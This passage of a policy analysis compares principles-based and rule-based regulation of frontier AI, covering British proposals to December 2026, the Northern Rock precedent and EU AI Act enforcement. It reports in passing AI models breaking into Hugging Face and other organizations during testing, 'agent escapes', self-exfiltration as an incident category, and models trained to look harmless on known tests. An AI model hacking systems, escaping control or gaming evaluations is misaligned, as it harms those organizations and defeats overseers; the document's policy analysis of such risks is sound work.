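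The paper therefore makes three recommendations. First, governments should start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules where they already know what to require. Second, regulators and independent outsiders should closely monitor how developers comply. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Third, governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge and regulators learn more, the regime should gradually become more rule-based.

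### Whether the assumptions still hold

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions and say that rules might be preferable if any of these is wrong. By their own method, this seems to hold for only six of the seven. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of the assumptions better than others.

One reason to prefer principles to detailed rules is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since testing required only before public release would have come too late. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 blueprint for a federal regime, also says there is evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous thresholds before any public release. But the blueprint lists five areas of risk for a statute: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful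 manipulation, and AI systems that act outside human control. A legislature can probably specify which dangers to test for, even if it can't yet specify how. The case for detailed rules would be much stronger if the risks became stable and well understood.

The second assumption, that many safety practices are immature, holds well for capability testing and the strongest forms of security, the two areas where Anthropic reported difficulties when it revised its policy. Writing a safety framework is a more mature practice. California and the European Union already require developers to have one, so a rule that developers must publish a framework is no longer premature, though these requirements don't show that anyone knows what a good framework contains.

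The third assumption, that developers are best placed to invent new safety measures, probably still holds. ARI wants government to set the standards but agrees that the companies have the deepest technical expertise. If universities or public institutes could develop safety measures equally well, prescribing methods to developers would sacrifice less.

The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks support it, since both companies cited what competitors might do. Anthropic's voluntary pause on releases in November 2026 is some evidence against it. Of the seven assumptions, only this one would weaken the case for rules if it were false, because companies that wanted what the public wanted could safely have more freedom. Schuett and colleagues concede that even a conflict of interest could support either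 approach, because a company might interpret a principle too generously or follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

Their fifth assumption, that regulators lack expertise and information, is less true now that Britain and the United States have public institutes that test frontier models. But neither institute is a regulator, and ARI's plan would still need dedicated funding and special hiring powers. A government with enough experts of its own could write better rules, though it could also make better judgments under principles.

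The sixth assumption is the most doubtful. Schuett and colleagues think officials can judge whether a company's practices are adequate much more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since an examiner can mark an essay without being able to specify a good one in advance. But no principles-based regulator for frontier AI exists, so the assumption is untested, and Anthropic's trouble with its biological threshold suggests that judging can be very hard. If officials cannot tell good testing from bad, they cannot enforce a principle that depends on the difference, and a crude rule that they can check may work better.

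The seventh assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This seems right for the largest companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both still at the frontier after the US government restricted their models in June 2026. It is less convincing for a start-up that has just crossed a compute threshold. If the law comes to cover many more developers, certainty will matter more and, by Kaplow's reasoning, the effort of writing a rule will be easier to justify.

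### The case for rules now

ARI thinks governments should not wait for regulators to learn by experience. It argues that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so officials have no fixed standard to hold developers to. ARI calls principles "ultimately insufficient", but it is criticizing policy proposals that stop at general aims, and only indirectly principles-based regulators.

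Another argument for specific rules is that they limit government power. ARI wants the consequences of a breach to be safe from "political whims", and says that the Trump administration has been regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. Published rules would let a developer see in advance what might stop a release, and help a court decide whether officials had treated the developer fairly. A broad principle gives much less protection against an official who is hostile to the company or too friendly with it.

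Under ARI's blueprint, developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them. For each of the five areas of risk, a developer would have to explain in its framework how it tests its models and why those tests are enough. It would also have to set thresholds for action, defined by model behavior or test results, and state when it will notify the government. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the level of safety they require.

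The usual objection to specific rules is that they go out of date and companies learn to game them. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which built diesel cars that met emissions limits in tests and exceeded them on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to look harmless on a known set of questions. ARI accepts that fixed standards will sometimes lag behind the technology, and would give the government emergency powers for those cases.

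ARI's plan is also less rule-based than it sounds. The requirement to explain why tests are "sufficient" and the ban on lowering safety levels both leave a great deal to judgment. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but someone would have to decide whether the public would be no less safe. A private body might check whether a developer follows its framework, but only government would check whether the framework meets the federal standards.

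The main disagreement is over who sets the minimum and how soon. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and let developers propose the details, while ARI would have government set a binding minimum early and then raise it. ARI has the better case on publishing, reporting and notification, and Schuett and colleagues mostly agree that reporting requirements can be specific. A detailed rule on the content of the tests still looks premature. A sensible statute could specify the areas of risk, the timing and the reporting, as in the third version of the testing requirement, and leave the choice of tests open.

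### Specificity and permission

None of this settles whether a developer should need permission before releasing a model. A license can depend on a broad principle or an exact rule, and so can a statutory duty. The testing requirement could take any of these forms:

| | Broad principle | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| License | The developer waits for approval, which the authority grants if it finds the testing adequate | The developer waits for approval, which the authority grants if the model scores 60 percent or less on the named questions |
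| Statutory duty | The developer can release without approval, and the government can penalize it later if the testing was inadequate | The developer can release without approval, and the government can penalize it later if it skipped the named questions or the model scored above 60 percent |

A principles-based regulator starts from broad principles by definition, but it can add rules underneath them, as the Financial Services Authority did.

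American nuclear regulation shows that a government can change how specific its requirements are while still requiring a license. According to Schuett and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first imposed specific requirements on power plants. From the 1990s it moved toward broader ones, because the old requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and yet seemed too burdensome. Operators still needed a license. Schuett and colleagues add that nuclear technology came out of the military, so government at first knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

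Whether licensing is a heavier burden than a broad statutory duty depends partly on how specifically the requirements are worded. A developer that only has to pass a named test to get a license knows when it has done enough, while one under a broad duty can release its model and still be arguing a year later about whether its testing was adequate.

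## How a principles-based regulator would work

The main attraction of having a regulator enforce the principles, rather than the courts, is that an official can ask about a developer's testing all along. A developer under a broad duty is then less likely to be arguing about that testing a year after release.

Ritchie and colleagues describe their British version in about a page. It has three obligations, which cover intolerable risk, model theft and transparency. The first applies to development as well as deployment, so it would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. An independent regulator with expert staff would supervise the developers, take enforcement action where necessary, and revise the requirements as the technology changes. To limit the burden, the requirements would build on the Seoul commitments, an earlier G7 agreement and the EU's rules for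 the most powerful models.

In August 2026, shortly after Andy Burnham became prime minister, Ritchie made the case again in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and went a little further. The article includes mandatory testing before deployment, but mainly argues that government should "properly enforce" what companies promised in Seoul. But enforcing those commitments as written would mostly mean holding each company to a threshold it had picked for itself. The regulator would need the first obligation in order to challenge that threshold.

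### The other British principles

The British government's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers expected existing regulators to apply them to uses of AI in their own fields. The principles had no statutory force and placed no duty on a company for training a model.

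No regulator therefore had the job of asking a developer what dangerous things its model could do. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation" at the time.

The existing regulators were also short of money and staff. Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee worried in 2024 that they were under-resourced compared with developers who could "command vast resources". A witness later told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that regulators were neither well resourced nor empowered to deal with AI.

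The Conservative government conceded in February 2024 that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable models. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the government's demanding conditions for legislating: existing safeguards were inadequate, ministers doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures properly, and existing legal powers were insufficient. Labour won the election that July before anyone had applied these conditions.

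### From principle to penalty

Ritchie and colleagues specify how the process starts and, in general terms, how it ends, but say little about what happens in between. The table fills the gaps with the usual practice of British regulators in finance and workplace safety. Its example is an invented developer whose new model may be good at breaking into computer networks.

| Step | What happens | Where the step comes from |
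|---|---|---|
| Principle | The law forbids the developer to impose intolerable risks on society | Ritchie and colleagues |
| Guidance | The regulator publishes what it expects from tests of hacking ability, and accepts other methods that work as well | Inferred from financial regulation |
| Evidence | The developer sends in its results and explains why its safeguards are enough | Partly specified: developers must provide relevant information, but the proposal does not ask for a reasoned case |
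| Review | Examiners question the staff who ran the tests and have some of the tests repeated | Supervisory powers specified, method inferred |
| Private correction | Examiners find that the testers gave the model too little time. The developer agrees in writing to test again and to take no new customers meanwhile | Inferred from bank supervision |
| Formal order | The developer misses the deadline, and the regulator orders it to restrict the model until the tests are done | Enforcement specified, orders inferred from workplace safety, where inspectors can demand improvements by a set date or stop dangerous work at once |
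| Penalty | The regulator fines the developer, which can appeal to a tribunal | Enforcement specified, fines and appeals inferred from financial regulation |

The word "intolerable" is the hardest part for a developer to interpret. A company may know that its model slightly raises the chance of a serious cyberattack, but not whether that increase is intolerable. Guidance helps, especially if the regulator promises not to penalize anyone who follows it, but the regulator then has to accept the harmful results when its guidance is wrong.

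A committee of MPs has suggested another way to reduce the uncertainty. It wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a regulator to enforce the result, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This seems better than leaving the whole question to the regulator, because how much danger the public should live with is a political decision and voters can remove ministers. Ministers may be reluctant to set a figure, though, and a statement as vague as the principle would not reduce the uncertainty.

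A principles-based regulator should do most of its useful work by getting developers to fix problems privately. An examiner who spots a weak test can get the developer to run a better one within days, without lawyers. Formal orders matter partly because they give the developer a reason to agree to such fixes.

Outsiders cannot see whether the examiner was too lenient, or stricter with one company than with its rival. As ordinary safeguards, examiners could record their reasons, a second team could review a sample of cases, and the regulator could publish what it had asked for once the security risk had passed. The MPs add that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

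A regulator's discretion can also extend to questions that the principles don't cover. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and chose which businesses would get early access to prepare their defenses. Ritchie argues that a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made that choice. That may be right, but none of the three obligations covers how to share out access to a model that is both dangerous and useful. Banks, hospitals and water companies would all have a good claim. If Parliament wants a regulator to choose among them, it should say so in the statute and set criteria.

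### The Financial Services Authority before 2008

Britain has tried principles-based supervision on banks. The Financial Services Authority had eleven high-level principles for the firms it regulated. One required a firm to maintain adequate financial resources, and another to be open and cooperative with its regulators. In the years before the financial crisis, the authority was relying more on principles and promoting the approach abroad.

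Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that got most of its funding from financial markets rather than savers' deposits. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it could not replace the money. In September its customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalized it in February 2008.

The authority's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised the bank, and it published their findings in March 2008. They identified four main failings:

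- Supervisors did not press the bank's management hard enough about the weakness of its business model as market conditions changed.
- The supervisors' own managers did not check the quality and intensity of their work.
- Too few people were supervising the bank directly.
- The authority did not make full use of the information it had about the risks.

The authority had allowed three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, the longest interval in its system, and had not given the bank a program for fixing its risks. The auditors could not confirm that supervisors had properly applied the authority's own framework.

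These are mostly failures by supervisors to do their job. The bank was already required to have adequate financial resources, and a determined supervisor could have used that requirement to demand a safer source of funding. Detailed rules gave little protection either. In June 2007, under an elaborate set of international rules, the authority allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank announced a higher dividend the next month.

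The Turner Review of March 2009, by the authority's chairman, Adair Turner, covered more than one bank and was more critical of the thinking behind the supervision. It found that the authority had assumed that markets generally correct themselves and that a firm's senior managers are better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. Supervisors therefore concentrated on whether a bank had suitable systems and processes, and seldom challenged its strategy. They also focused too much on individual firms and too little on the financial system as a whole. Turner called for more intrusive supervision and for much tougher capital and liquidity requirements, so he did not treat better supervision as a complete answer.

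So the principles were not the main cause, but they contributed. Principles-based regulation leaves the method to the company because the company knows more, and supervisors can easily go on to assume that the company also knows best. Lax supervision is also harder to notice under a principle. A breach of a numerical limit is easy to identify, but if a supervisor never asks whether a bank's funding is "adequate", there may be no visible sign of a problem until customers queue to withdraw their money. Hector Sants, then the authority's chief executive, acknowledged in 2009 that the approach does not work with people who have no principles.

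The authority could also vary or withdraw the permission that banks needed to operate, a power that a purely principles-based AI regulator would lack. If supervision was this weak even with licensing, an AI regulator that could not license developers would need strong powers to issue orders.

### Staff, capture and independence

In one respect, an AI regulator would have an easier job than a banking regulator. The Financial Services Authority supervised tens of thousands of firms, while a frontier AI regulator might supervise fewer than ten and could give each one a permanent team. It would need to, because three years between assessments would be far too long in this industry. Anthropic, for example, moved from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its safety policy in under five months.

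Small numbers, however, make regulatory capture more likely, where officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Examiners who spend every week with the same few engineers may start to see problems as the engineers do, and may hope for a job at the developer at several times their salary. Rotating the teams and making officials wait before joining a developer would both help, although a long wait could put off good applicants. The Northern Rock findings suggest that senior staff should also check the examiners' work regularly.

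Capture by ministers is just as plausible in Britain. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained publicly that the Financial Services Authority was inhibiting respectable businesses. In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority after judging its plans to promote growth insufficient, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The leaders of an AI regulator with the same vague instruction to support growth would know that they could be replaced for the same reason. Fixed terms for them and a budget that ministers do not set each year would give the regulator some protection. Financial regulators get such a budget from a levy on the firms they supervise, but so few developers would pay an AI levy that each would have a lot of influence over the regulator.

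### Whether AISI should become the regulator

Britain already has a public body with the right expertise, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs people who can test frontier models. It is also well funded by the standards of this field. Its American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

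The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent statutory regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The practical case is good because few people can do this work, and a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for them. A regulator built from AISI could also act on its own testers' findings.

AISI currently has no power to make a company hand over a model or fix a problem. Its access to models depends on companies' cooperation, which has evidently varied. By 2024 it had reportedly failed to get access to some developers' models. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that new statutory powers should replace the voluntary approach. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic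 expert warns of catastrophe*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October AISI was again seeing major American models before release.

The argument against making AISI the regulator is that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical institute that advances the science of testing and supports outside assessments, but does not regulate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has praised AISI for starting large-scale tests as soon as it gets access to a model. If every finding could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably slow the testing down.

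Ritchie and colleagues tentatively favoured separation. They thought the case for it would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American AI models as overreach. Their template was the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives expert advice from within government and leaves regulation to others.

Companies might stop talking to AISI even if it is separate from the regulator, for fear that it will pass on what it learns. Writing in August 2026, Ritchie calls this a serious concern and proposes strict limits on what the two bodies share. AISI already keeps confidential information from the competition and communications regulators, and Ritchie says that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. Ritchie also points out that voluntary cooperation may weaken anyway as models get more dangerous. If AISI tells a company about a new risk and the company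 does nothing, the warning could later support a negligence claim, so the company may prefer not to hear it.

Strictly limiting what AISI can share with the regulator is reasonable but incomplete. Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and the developer plans to release it anyway. Under a strict limit, AISI may be unable to warn the regulator. But if the law requires the developer to report AISI's findings, companies again have a reason to keep AISI out. A workable rule might keep routine results confidential, with an exception for grave and imminent danger. The regulator would also need its own power to examine models, or it would depend on whatever the developer chose to send.

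Accountability is another reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director because its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Such a delay is a minor annoyance from a research body, but it would be unacceptable for a regulator with power over some of the world's largest companies to treat Parliament that way. On balance, separation looks right, provided the regulator can hire enough experts of its own.

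### British policy from 2024 to December 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, referred more loosely to establishing "the appropriate legislation". Ministers later told a Commons committee that they would shortly consult on binding rules and give AISI a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to test AI "long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing investment, particularly from America, may explain the delay.

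By the summer of 2026 Parliament was getting impatient. In a Lords debate in June, Lord Holmes suggested an AI bill covering all sectors, and another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to examine the proposals before a bill was introduced (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him.

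#### A ban, and a clause in the cyber bill

The first bill aimed specifically at the most advanced AI was a private member's bill drafted by ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September, and it would ban artificial superintelligence, Mondaq (2026) reported. The bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the authorities. It would also monitor and restrict the resources that could be used to build one. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Private members' bills seldom become law without government support. Even if this one passed, it would prohibit a kind of system without setting up a principles-based regulator for the models that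 companies are building now.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

On October 19, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services such as energy, water and health. Accounts of the AI provisions differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize them if they refused. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company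 used its model. Smith complains that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, says in *Cyber security* that the bill does too little. Miller says the AI clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but leaves reporting of near misses voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister offered to answer later in writing.

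Even on Smith's reading, the clause concerns cyber risks to important services. It would not require a developer to keep the risk of a biological attack tolerable, nor would it create a specialist AI regulator. It could still matter a good deal, because AISI has never had the power to inspect and test. The government rejected a separate proposal from the Lords for "kill-switch" powers over data centers and AI systems, arguing that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

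#### The committee's plan

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, contains the plan closest to what Ritchie and colleagues want. The MPs praised AISI's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator" and that cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in British law, including undefined levels of acceptable risk and weak protection for whistleblowers.

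They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service. This is much more specific than the 2025 proposal. It is also closer to licensing, because developers of high-risk systems would have to submit safety assessments to independent scrutiny before deployment, and the regulator could then block the release. Unlike under licensing, developers would not need the regulator's approval to release a system if it did not intervene.

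#### Burnham's four principles

On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI had reached a turning point. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which AISI warned, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The prime minister then set out four principles:

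1. People must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the labs.
4. AI must serve good ends, and developers should keep powerful models away from bad actors.

The second and third are close to what the committee had recommended, and its chair, Liam Byrne, welcomed them. He also asked whether the companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, had themselves said intervention was needed.

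These principles differ in kind from those of Ritchie and colleagues because they bind nobody yet. Burnham wants other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced a new cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of public services. It said the government would pass the cyber bill but did not promise a bill on frontier developers.

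The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the government's reluctance explicit on December 6. Asked whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing, he said this could leave Britain without access to the best models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. In this view, having rules and "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having the companies and no rules.

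Losing access is a real risk, but "no one to regulate" is an exaggeration when Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The position is also hard to reconcile with the cyber bill, at least if Smith is right about the powers in it. And it leaves Burnham's third principle with little legal backing, since a developer can, for now, refuse to let independent experts into its offices.

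## How the European Union turns broad obligations into detailed practice

The European Union's approach has the legal backing that Burnham's principles lack. Its AI Act places broad duties on frontier developers, a code of practice explains how to meet them, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. Although the duties are statutory, this is the closest system in force to a principles-based regulator, because a specialist supervisor judges each developer's practices against broad wording.

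### What the Act requires

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. "Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office to request
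- tell companies that build on the model enough to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the material it used for training

Open-source developers escape the first two duties, unless their model has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties that Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk, a class that normally begins at 10^25 FLOP. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art tools, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

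These are almost pure principles, since the article specifies no tests, no tolerable level of risk and no deadline in days. But they do require a developer's security to be adequate, so ARI's complaint that no current law requires adequate safety practices seems too strong for Europe.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and that the extra duties should not apply. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a weak argument does not delay them. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time few of them will be near the frontier.

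### Who wrote the code

Independent experts drafted the code in four working groups, three of which worked on safety and security. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired those three. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the Schuett and Ritchie papers, was a vice-chair.

The groups published drafts and asked companies and others for comments. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still had key performance indicators alongside its measures, but the final safety chapter has none. After the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters held a last round of surveys and workshops with developers. The finished code was published on July 10, 2025, and has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

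### The safety chapter, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security in 40 pages. A hypothetical example shows how the main ones fit together. A developer learns on March 1 that its next model will cross the threshold, notifies the Commission on March 15, and plans to release the model on September 1.

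The developer must have a finished safety framework by April 12, four weeks after it notified the Commission, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes how the developer will assess risks, what safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and who in the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when a model will reach the next level of danger. After the release, the developer reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it.

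**Risk identification.** Every signatory must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could happen.

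The developer then tests the model. Its testers have to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in those scenarios could, and they need a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

**Acceptance criteria.** For each of the four dangers, the developer defines measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Suppose a model in the first tier for cyberattacks helps trained hackers work faster, and a model in the second breaks into well-defended networks alone. The developer might accept the first tier if it monitors customers' accounts, but not accept the second under any conditions. It must then leave a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model. If the results come close to the second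 tier, the developer should probably act as though the model had reached it.

Signatories to the European code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul. Anthropic has dropped its own commitment to pause, but both it and OpenAI have signed the code. The code shares a weakness with the Seoul promise, since each company writes its own risk tiers, but it improves on Seoul by requiring companies to justify those tiers to an official who can ask questions.

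By September 1 the developer must give the AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

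So the AI Office may not see the evidence until the day of release or later, by which time a licensing authority would already have ruled on it.

For incident reporting, the code replaces "without undue delay" with exact deadlines. These run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
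|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

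### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list, although Zhipu did sign at Seoul.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

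The Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, so it still binds Meta, which refused. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, which the Commission has endorsed as adequate, while Meta has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

Signing the code protects a company less than it might seem to, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. European standards bodies may eventually write a harmonized standard, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply.

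For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

The European Commission can demand information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the developer informally first.

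If a provider's answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can require access to the model for this evaluation.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to take measures to comply with the Act, put safeguards in place against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

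This article is oddly worded. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the second is about appointing a representative in the EU) but leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text makes it harder to request safeguards than a withdrawal. A developer facing a withdrawal would surely argue that the harsher step needs at least as much evidence.

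The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

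Others can help the AI Office find problems. The office has opened one channel for complaints from the public and another for whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model can also report its provider, under rules in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

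### Enforcement so far

The first test came in July 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The officials are better placed to know what their office was told, but a confidential warning to the AI Office does not inform Parliament or the public.

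Campaigners had pressed the Commission to use its powers early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI argued that the opening months would probably shape enforcement for a long time. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq.

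In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent developers requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's incidents and that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

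On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

This is a fairly quick start for a new regulator but slow by the industry's standards, since the formal investigation would begin about five months after the breaches. The Commission also has a diplomatic reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that the EU would face consequences.

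### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

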